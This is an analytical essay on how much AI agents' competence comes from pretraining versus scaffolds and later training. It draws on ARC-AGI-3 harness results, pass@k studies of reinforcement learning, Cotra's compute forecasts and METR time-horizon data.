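The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between calls, and when the conversation grows too long, it uses compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary. Neither harness contains information about the games or code for planning.

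Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again each time. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the log passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both faults raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect in the same direction.

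Astra's score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% even with no reasoning, which is puzzling. If that setting really turns off the private reasoning, the Provider Adapter has none to preserve, so most of the gain must come from how the harness handles the rest of the record. This fits what the *Dungeons & Dragons* player noticed in 2023, that how a loop summarises the past can determine whether the model stays coherent.

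We can also use these figures to compare the effects of the model and the scaffold. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the better model gained 55 points. A better scaffold then raised Astra's score another 37 points, to 99.9%, through a fairly small change in how the loop manages its memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the two harnesses.

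In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat rules, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what it observed. A person would once have had to write such a scaffold. Nakajima's advice to build the simplest thing that can build itself now looks fairly practical, at least for games with fixed rules and a definite end.

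### Trained for the loop

By 2026, simple loops did produce working agents. But the models inside these loops had also been trained to act, so their success doesn't by itself show that prediction was sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The page for mini-swe-agent recommends the program for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so developers can train a model in the same loop they later use to test it.

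Training can also take over work that the scaffold used to do. Auto-GPT's prompt instructed the model to write a plan and criticize itself before every command. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason privately before they reply or use a tool, and that this reasoning is retained as the conversation continues. Developers can therefore remove the code that prompted for a plan, but a few hundred words of prompt have been replaced by a training run that only a handful of companies can afford. This kind of training may also explain part of Astra's trouble in the Standard harness, where the model had to work without a kind of memory it had always had in training.

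The early failures are just as ambiguous. GPT-4 was not a base model either, and its developers had trained it mainly to converse with people. It may have been more capable of acting than its performance in Auto-GPT showed. That would fit the experience of Herd's reader, who found that the model kept to the subject while a person was replying to it but strayed from it when it was replying only to itself.

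## How much of an agent's competence comes from pretraining, and how much from later training?

When reinforcement learning raises an agent's success rate from 5% to 50%, the agent may have learned something new, or it may only do more often what it could already do. The strongest version of the argument is that a model has everything it needs by the end of pretraining, which can be true only if the second explanation is right. Researchers try to find out which explanation is right by giving the model from before reinforcement learning more attempts.

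### One attempt or many

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A starting model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A trained model that solves it half the time is far better in a single attempt, but has almost no advantage over 64. Training in this case is elicitation, because it makes success more frequent on problems the starting model could already solve. If the trained model stays ahead however many attempts both models get, training has probably taught it something new.

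In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how often a random group of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in 64 attempts give a pass@8 of about 24%.

The test can err in both directions. A model that makes enough attempts at a question with a short answer will sometimes guess it, and the guess counts as a success. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64. Language models also give some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts any of them would eventually produce a solution. "Unsolvable" in these studies therefore means only that the model didn't solve the problem in the number of attempts the researchers made.

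### Reasoning that was already there

The case for elicitation is strongest in mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training had made some solutions common, and the models had apparently lost a few others.

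Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, can extend the range of problems the model solves. Later work reports that longer reinforcement learning can also do this, so Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning did not may partly reflect short training runs.

If the ability is already in the base model, we should be able to get it out without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by changing only how they sampled text from the model. They sampled whole answers in proportion to p(answer)^α, where α is greater than 1, which makes answers with a high overall probability much more likely to be chosen.

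This differs from the usual method of favouring the most likely token at each step. Suppose a model begins a solution with approach X 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it begins with approach Y and always continues in the same way. With α at 4, favouring likely tokens makes X the first choice 84% of the time. Favouring likely whole answers picks Y more than 99% of the time, because Y's only answer has a probability of 40%, compared with 6% for each answer that begins with X. This method accounts for where a first step leads, but it takes more computation because the program has to generate and compare many partial answers.

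With this method, base models matched a leading reinforcement learning algorithm on single answers and sometimes beat it, without further training or outside feedback. That is good evidence that they already had the ability. But the tests in this line of work are narrow. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), a follow-up, tests two base models with about 7 billion parameters and a small instruction-tuned one on mathematics problems, short programs and science questions. These tasks don't require the models to act on anything or respond to what happens.

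*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) identified internal directions that each make a base model show a particular reasoning behaviour. The base model wrote the text, while a classifier taken from a trained reasoning model determined when to switch each direction on. If this combination performs nearly as well as the trained model, training mainly taught the model when to use behaviours it already had. The amount of performance recovered depended strongly on whether the reasoning model had learned through reinforcement learning or distillation.

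The title's distinction between "how" and "when" supports the elicitation argument less than it seems to. The classifier comes from the trained model, so the base model needed the trained model's help to use these behaviours at the right time. Checking its work or abandoning a plan at the right time is a large part of an agent's competence.

### Seventy-eight demonstrations

In *LIMI* ("less is more for intelligent agency"), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 78 demonstrations of programming and research work. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 demonstrations from another dataset raised its score to only 47.8%, and fine-tuning it on a set of 260 lowered the score to 29.2%.

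Four doctoral students produced the demonstrations by working with GPT-5 in a command-line program until each task was complete. The demonstrations averaged 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, which is still tiny compared with pretraining. Seventy-eight examples are too few to teach a model to program, so GLM-4.5 must have been able to program before this training.

But GLM-4.5 had not learned this from prediction alone. Before the 78 demonstrations, it had already been through Z.ai's post-training. *GLM-4.5* (2025), its technical report, describes it as a model for agents, reasoning and coding. After post-training, it had the best overall score in a comparison of leading models at calling functions, and came close to Claude Sonnet 4 on a test of customer-service tasks. The result with the 78 demonstrations therefore shows that a model that is already an agent can be improved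 with very little further training, but it is almost no evidence about base models.

The improvement also carried over poorly to other tasks. On seven other benchmarks, the scores Xiao and colleagues list average 42.1% before fine-tuning and 45.6% after when the model used the same command-line program. Without the program, the average rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. The model may mainly have learned to work in that program on that kind of task. The paper's example query is a five-part project to build a web version of the board game Gomoku, and AgencyBench also includes a Gomoku project. If that query was among the 78 training queries, the training and test tasks overlap.

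A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, improved from 17.0% to 34.3% after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, but still scored lower than the larger model had before fine-tuning. This fits the idea that a few examples bring out more from a stronger model, whatever made it strong.

### Questions that take two searches

An agent's chance of completing a task depends on both the number of attempts it gets and how much it can do in each one. Answering "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" takes one search to find the director and another to find the nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't look up both, however many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction.

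The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and ran it in a ReAct loop with a search tool. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on 200 questions, and another to imitate 200 model solutions to the same questions. They counted how many of 100 test problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt. Mathematics problems without tools served as a control because the training contained no mathematics.

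| Problems | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the chained questions, reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that it "meaningfully teaches new capabilities", in contrast to the earlier results in mathematics. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least five of the six changes would be gains about one time in nine. In the mathematics control, which reinforcement learning had no reason to affect, it gained three problems and lost three. Imitating search demonstrations raised the mathematics total by five, more than the net gain of four from reinforcement learning on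 the chained questions.

It is also odd that the trained model did slightly worse than the starting model when given a single attempt at the chained questions, getting 33.5% correct against 36.3%. Reinforcement learning rewards success in single attempts, so the training seems not to have worked very well.

The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is more convincing. On chained questions, nine problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. A split at least that favourable to reinforcement learning would occur by chance about once in 93 times. The model trained by imitation also varied its searches much less, trying an average of 15 different search sequences over 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

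This may not be a weakness of imitation in general. Zhai and colleagues built their demonstrations from annotations that mark which paragraphs contain the answer, so the demonstrator knew where to look, like the experts in Ortega and colleagues' example who always know which box contains the prize. Artificial demonstrations can also work poorly for other reasons. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on real runs in which a model had used tools from start to finish, and another on written solutions with some steps replaced by tool calls. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model trained on real runs solved 72.9% within 32 attempts, and the other solved 22.2%. The comparison doesn't include the model's score before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the real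 runs helped and how much the artificial ones hurt.

Zhai and colleagues also examined what reinforcement learning had changed. Both the starting model and the trained one stopped improving after two searches, so training had not led to longer chains of searches. The starting model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's search queries and lower probability to its reasoning about the results. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as a reweighting of strategies that the model already had. This can be compatible with their claim about new capabilities, because reweighting can turn something a model does once in 10,000 attempts into something it does once in ten.

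### Better recovery, but not better steps

The most detailed study of what training adds is *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on several interactive tasks, including function calling, database queries and terminal work. The trained models stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. This agrees with the findings of Zhai's group, but the evidence is broader because it covers several tasks, training algorithms and model families.

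The researchers tested the obvious explanation, that the trained model chooses better actions. They took situations from the middle of both models' runs, had each model propose 16 next actions for each situation, and compared the average quality. They could score single actions reliably on two tasks. In DeepCoder-MT, the model writes a program, sees which tests it fails and revises it, so they scored each action by the share of tests the program passed. In FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player must reach a goal without falling through the ice, they calculated the exact value of every move.

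They then repeated the comparison right after a mistake. In FrozenLake, they inserted a random move that took the player further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, right after an inserted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
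| Starting model's success after the mistake | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success after the mistake | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was clearly better than the starting model after a mistake, but in ordinary situations it was no better and if anything slightly worse. Its advantage appeared mostly in the later part of a run. For function calling, the researchers collected 191 runs that had reached a real error and had each model write the next call. The trained model corrected the error 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

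The pattern also appears outside agent tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the reasoning models made logical errors more often (51.1% against 41.4%) but recovered from a much larger share of them. When there was no detectable error, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time. But the instruction-tuned models recovered better on LogiQA2, a logic test, so reasoning training doesn't improve recovery on every task.

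We would expect training a model on its own actions to improve recovery. The decline in ordinary steps is more surprising, and seems to come from a generous limit on the number of turns. A model that can see its test results and try again loses little by submitting a poor first program. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the usual ten turns in DeepCoder-MT, the trained 4-billion model solved 29.2% of the problems within eight attempts, while the starting model solved 34.0%. With all ten turns, the trained model led by 59.0% to 48.3%. When they varied the limit during training, the model reached 38.1% with few turns and 61.2% with all ten, and its single steps no longer got worse. The decline therefore came from this training setup, and other setups can improve single steps as well as recovery.

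### Likely steps, unlikely runs

Zhu and colleagues also measured the surprise of the trained model's actions on the terminal tasks, defined as −ln p, where p is the probability the starting model assigned to an action. The trained model's actions had an average surprise of 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the starting model's own actions, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. The trained model's individual actions were therefore ones the starting model might well have taken.

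Over complete runs, however, the log-probability of the trained model's successes averaged 228 higher under the trained model than under the starting model. For the starting model's successes, the average difference was 26. The gap remained large when the researchers compared runs of similar length.

A simple calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and at each step the trained model chooses a particular action 80% of the time and the starting model 40% of the time. The starting model is clearly capable of each action on its own. But the trained model completes the whole sequence about once in 87 attempts, and the starting model about once in 91 million, because halving the probability at each of 20 steps makes the sequence about a million times rarer.

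The calculation exaggerates the practical difference, because a task can usually be completed in many ways. The figure of 228 also covers every word of the model's reasoning, so putting the same idea in different words changes the probability. Still, the calculation shows how an agent can learn to finish long tasks without learning any new steps.

This counts as elicitation if competence means being able to produce each step, since the starting model could already do that. But training supplied the ability to finish the task in a realistic number of attempts, and that sense of competence matters more for the original argument. Nobody can run an agent 91 million times, and even if they could, somebody would have to recognise the one good run. The starting model's ability to produce each step still explains why training can work at all.

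### What reinforcement learning needs to start with

A model can only learn from rewards it sometimes gets. The method that all three groups used, GRPO, runs several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the score

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that task. With groups of eight attempts and a success rate of one in 1,000, more than 99% of groups would contain no success.

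Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Qwen3-4B improved steadily, but Qwen2.5-7B soon stalled with an average reward near zero. They then removed the problems that Qwen2.5-7B always or never solved and adjusted the mix of difficulty to suit it, after which it improved too. Pretraining and earlier tuning therefore limit what reinforcement learning can achieve at first, though the limit can rise as the model improves and can learn from harder tasks.

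These studies used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and short training runs, so they can't show how much the far longer training of a commercial agent adds. Most of them also start from models already trained to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues call Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B their base models, but those names normally refer to the post-trained releases. Another of their starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had been trained on the written reasoning of a much larger model. Some of the ability these studies attribute to the base model may therefore come from post-training.

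### Agent transcripts in pretraining

Ordinary text contains little trial and error, so developers now generate examples of it and add them to the pretraining data. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) starts from finished software projects and has a language model invent a sequence of tool calls and results that could have produced them. The invented steps may contain errors, but each sequence ends in real code.

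*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian company Yandex on a model with 80 billion parameters, measures how training after general pretraining affects performance as an agent. After pretraining the model on 17.5 trillion tokens, Yandex added a stage of worked reasoning and agent runs. It then gave versions from before and after this stage the same short fine-tuning and tested them as agents. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%. On VitaBench, a set of interactive tasks, the share solved in one attempt rose from 15.7% to 23.6%, and the share solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 36.5% to 52.0%. The gap between the versions widened with more attempts, whereas it would have closed if the stage had only made existing successes more frequent, but four attempts are too few to settle the matter.

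The stage mixed two kinds of data, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of the agent runs. Other experiments in the report help separate the effects of the two. A version trained on reasoning data but not on tool use did substantially worse than a rival base model on most agent tasks after the same fine-tuning. Adding agent runs to pretraining closed much of that gap and made later reinforcement learning steadier and more successful. The gains from particular sets of runs were modest, at about 3 percentage points each for web research and software engineering.

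*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, in which training on agent runs late in pretraining raised the model's pass@k on simulated customer-service tasks. The report calls good long agent runs extremely scarce, and the model's developers had to generate many of their own.

These results count against the idea that ordinary text was enough. If predicting human writing had supplied everything an agent needs, a few billion tokens of agent runs should have made little difference after fine-tuning. The model also learns from those runs through next-token prediction, so it is true that the finished base model learned to act by predicting text. But the 2022 argument was about text that people had written for their own purposes, and much of the text in these runs comes from other agents. Yandex even included runs from its own reinforcement learning, so its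 base model had learned partly from the results of an earlier model's post-training.

### Base models as agents

The direct way to test how much competence comes from pretraining is to run a base model in an agent loop. Few researchers have done this recently. Even Yandex fine-tuned its base model before testing it as an agent. *APTBench* (2025) introduced what it calls the first benchmark for the agent potential of base models, because the usual tests for such models have little to do with taking actions.

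*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) runs base models through complete software and research tasks. In ordinary scaffolds, their runs are often malformed or unstable. The paper therefore treats them "as continuation models rather than incomplete chat models", and adapts the scaffold so that the next action is a natural continuation of the text. With that change, the results distinguish between different base models, and even between stages of the same model's pretraining. This suggests that base models fail in standard scaffolds partly because those scaffolds are built for chat models. The result supports the idea that prediction supplies some ability to act, but a model can do better than other base models and still be far from doing the work reliably.

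Yandex's comparison of base models also suggests that prompt format can greatly affect scores. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored close to zero without an example in the prompt. With one worked example, it solved 38.1% of the problems on the first attempt. The two tests also used different sampling settings, so the example may not explain the whole difference. But one example can't have taught the model to program, so the first score badly understated its ability.

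A good score from a new base model would also be harder to interpret than it would have been in 2022. Yandex stores its agent runs as messages with separate roles for the user, the assistant and the tools, and recommends the same format for later training. Its base model has therefore already been trained on something very close to the loop in which people will use it. In ReAct, PaLM completed more than half of the household tasks. Current agents can do more impressive things, but PaLM's developers had not filled its training data with agent transcripts, so its result may be better evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary text than a higher score from a base model trained in 2026.

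## What does the argument imply about how soon capable agents arrive?

A forecaster who accepts the first four premises needs only two estimates to date the arrival of capable agents:

date of agents = date of a strong enough predictor + conversion lag

The conversion lag is the time people need to turn the predictor into an agent by writing code, collecting demonstrations or running more training. The fifth premise is that this lag is short. If an agent needs only a loop, the lag might be no longer than the three days it took to write BabyAGI. A round of fine-tuning would add a few months. Long reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces that nobody has built yet could take years.

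The inference is hard to test, because anyone whose agents fail can say the predictor wasn't strong enough yet. To make it a forecast, someone would have to say in advance which predictor should be strong enough, and neither Gao nor Veedrac did.

### A factor of 86,400

The length of the lag can change a forecast by decades. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, roughly one that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Her main estimates use the formula

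training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the model performs per second when it works at human speed. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length in seconds, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse.

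A text predictor gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is about one second. If a model instead ran a shop and got feedback only at the end of each day, each data point would take a day, or 86,400 seconds. If it needed as many data points as the text predictor, training would take 86,400 times as much compute.

Cotra works through a smaller case, a model that learns to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She estimates that training it with 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. By the same formula, training would cost about $60,000 if feedback every second were enough, and about $5 billion if the horizon were a day.

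For a transformative model, she gave separate estimates for three ranges of horizon length:

| Range | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

How many years a longer horizon adds depends on how fast training runs grow. If their effective compute, which includes the benefit of better algorithms, grows by a factor g each year, then

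extra years = log(86,400) / log(g)

If training runs grew only because computing became cheaper, and its price halved every 2.5 years as Cotra assumed, they would take 41 years to grow by a factor of 86,400. That would take eight years if effective compute grew fourfold each year, and five years if it grew tenfold.

### Which part of training dominates?

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Training a capable model involves skills with different horizons, just as writing a novel takes both grammar and a consistent plot. One view she had heard is that a model learns useful concepts by predicting what comes next, and then needs very little fine-tuning to reach human level on practical tasks. This is the 2022 argument stated in terms of a compute forecast, and it implies that H is near one second.

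On the opposite view, long tasks must make up a noticeable share of the training data, perhaps 1% or 10%. Even 1% would add a lot of time. If one data point in 100 takes a day and the rest take a second each, the average is 865 seconds. For the day-long data points to take no more time in total than the one-second ones, there can be at most one for every 86,400 short ones.

Cotra took long horizons seriously because people learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do. Evolution probably selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years, so training a model to have it might need feedback on a similar timescale. But she listed several ways to avoid such slow feedback. A model can imitate experts, people can reward steps that look promising without waiting for the outcome, and habits learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. At first she favoured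 the view that long tasks dominate, but she ended up very uncertain. She thought different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement over dates among the people she had talked to.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now thought that automating most of AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that models trained on short programming tasks might be able to automate it without learning new skills as efficiently as people do. She also gave significant weight to a scenario in which developers scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Reinforcement learning would still follow pretraining, but need many orders of magnitude less data.

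That is the short-lag inference with specific dates, but her reasons only partly support it. She had seen little evidence that models could learn long tasks more efficiently than she had thought. She had mainly changed her mind about whether the first transformative systems would need to learn such tasks. Other corrections brought the date forward, including a nearly tenfold increase in her estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020.

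### "Not 10 year tech"

McDonnell (2022) stated the inference more directly in *The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven*, published in November 2022, a few weeks after the ReAct paper. He wrote that agents of this kind were "not 10 year tech" and might be possible with existing tools. He made up a log in which a customer wants to cancel a meal kit. The model looks up the cancellation policy and the shipping date, runs a line of Python to count the days, finds that the deadline has passed and refers the case to a person.

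McDonnell conceded that the latest GPT-3 probably wouldn't do this consistently. A model would have to learn what its tools can do and which outcomes its users want. He called this training "the hard part" and expected the best results to come from reinforcement learning on a measure of success, such as how many readers of an advertisement go on to buy something. So he expected a short lag even though he didn't think prediction was enough. He was right about the method but too optimistic about the timing. He predicted increasingly useful applications over the next few months, but the first popular loops, in spring 2023, mostly failed.

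In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much developers could gain from cheap additions such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. They measured each gain by the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

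If effective compute grows fourfold each year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of progress, and a twentyfold gain about 26. This supports a modest version of the inference, in which additions that take little compute make an ability arrive a year or two earlier. It doesn't show that they can supply an ability that more pretraining would never have produced. The estimates also come from particular benchmarks, and the gains may not multiply when developers combine several methods.

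### From four minutes to twelve hours

METR's time horizons are the best available record for judging these forecasts. Most figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for o1 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success |
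|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the results for recent models by up to about a quarter. The Opus 4.6 figure includes the correction, but the January figures don't.

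If GPT-4 was already a strong enough predictor, the lag was nearly two years for one-hour tasks and nearly three years for 12-hour tasks. If only the predictors of 2025 were strong enough, the lag may have been a few months. We can't tell from the table which is right, because developers improved both the predictors and the later training from one model to the next. But people who expected agents to take decades to manage an afternoon's work were wrong, at least in software.

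METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas H in Cotra's formula measures how much experience a model needs for one piece of training feedback. The record is still relevant to Cotra's question, because if learning to do day-long tasks had required as many day-long data points as pretraining has tokens, no company could have paid for it by 2026. Developers must therefore have needed far fewer long examples, or found ways to teach long tasks with quicker feedback.

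Early progress doesn't by itself prove that next-token prediction supplied most of what agents needed, because effective training compute also grew faster than Cotra had assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies her largest error as underestimating algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year instead of 30%. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies effective compute by 243, compared with 3.7 for the slower one. So agents could have arrived earlier than she expected even if they had needed some long, compute-intensive training.

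### How far to trust the numbers

METR fits a curve to each model's results,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls on longer tasks. The task length for 80% success is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model that occasionally fails at trivial tasks gets a flatter curve, which can raise its estimated time horizon. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The length for 80% success almost doubled, to just over two hours.

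The choice of tasks matters more. METR uses about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five published machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the others. According to Lee, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 to 66 hours.

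Because time horizons grow exponentially, these errors affect the predicted dates less than they affect the horizons. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, if Opus 4.6's true time horizon was only six hours, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would arrive about four months later than the table suggests. Requiring higher reliability delays the date more. Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% success was only a little over an hour, so an agent that completes 12-hour tasks 80% of the time would arrive more than a year after one that completes them half the time.

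How soon capable agents arrive may depend most on the kind of work. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated list of results, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained with clear criteria for success. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If an agent's time horizon for some other kind of work is a hundredth as long but grows at the same rate, it will reach any given length almost two and a half years later. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks the result.

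Since May 2026, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) gives an updated set of METR results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. No model reached the required standard on work that depends on judgment. Faisal's figures are second-hand, so they are less certain than those in the table.

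### What produced the longer time horizons?

Simple changes to the scaffold explain little of the rise in METR's results. When METR switched the software framework for its tests, it ran five models in both the old and new versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon went from 122 minutes in the old framework to 164 in the new one, while o3's went from 94 to 78. These differences are small compared with the 90-fold rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. But a scaffold with a better memory, like the one that helped Astra so much in ARC-AGI-3, could still have a larger effect.

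The timing of the gains suggests that later training contributed a lot. The time horizon rose by less than half in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then about 40-fold in the next 15 months, to GPT-5. OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, o1, came out during the second period. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining.

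This evidence is circumstantial because companies rarely disclose which pretrained model they start from or how much computation they spend on each stage. We also can't simply divide the credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning, since a better predictor produces more successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

If reinforcement learning did produce most of the rise, much of the lag may have come from work that developers needed to do only once. In 2023, they had to find out which training methods worked, build environments for agents to practise in, and write programs to check the results. They can reuse much of this with the next predictor, so turning it into an agent might take months instead of years. The fifth premise could therefore have been wrong about GPT-4 but right about later models.

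How soon capable agents arrive also depends on whether the recent pace can last. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days since 2024. Reinforcement learning could have caused a temporary acceleration, because it started with little compute and developers could multiply that amount many times over. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of all training compute, its share can't keep growing quickly for long. On this account, part of the rapid rise came from agents catching up with what their predictors already made possible. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports is about 110 days, so no clear slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

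### Forecasts that turn on the lag

Redwood Research extrapolated from GPT-5 in August 2025 with a doubling time of 170 days. At that rate, agents would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, or around 2029. If each of those eight to nine doublings took 3.6 months instead, agents would get there in about two years and seven months, in early 2028. Redwood Research was not very confident in extrapolating over four years, because growth in computing might slow and automated research might speed up progress.

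In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that time horizons seemed to be about 20 times as long on easily checked programming tasks as on METR's tasks, when the forecast had been about four times. As a result, Redwood Research expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. The difference makes sense if much of the models' programming ability came from reinforcement learning, since developers can easily give a model accurate feedback on a program with good tests.

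Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for a much longer lag. In October 2025, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that it would take about a decade to make agents that could work like an employee. He said that current agents, among other things, couldn't remember what people taught them and weren't good enough at using a computer. He also said that OpenAI's early attempts to train agents on games and websites had come too soon, because those agents lacked the knowledge that language models later got from pretraining. He disagrees with the fast forecasters about how much work remains once a strong predictor exists.

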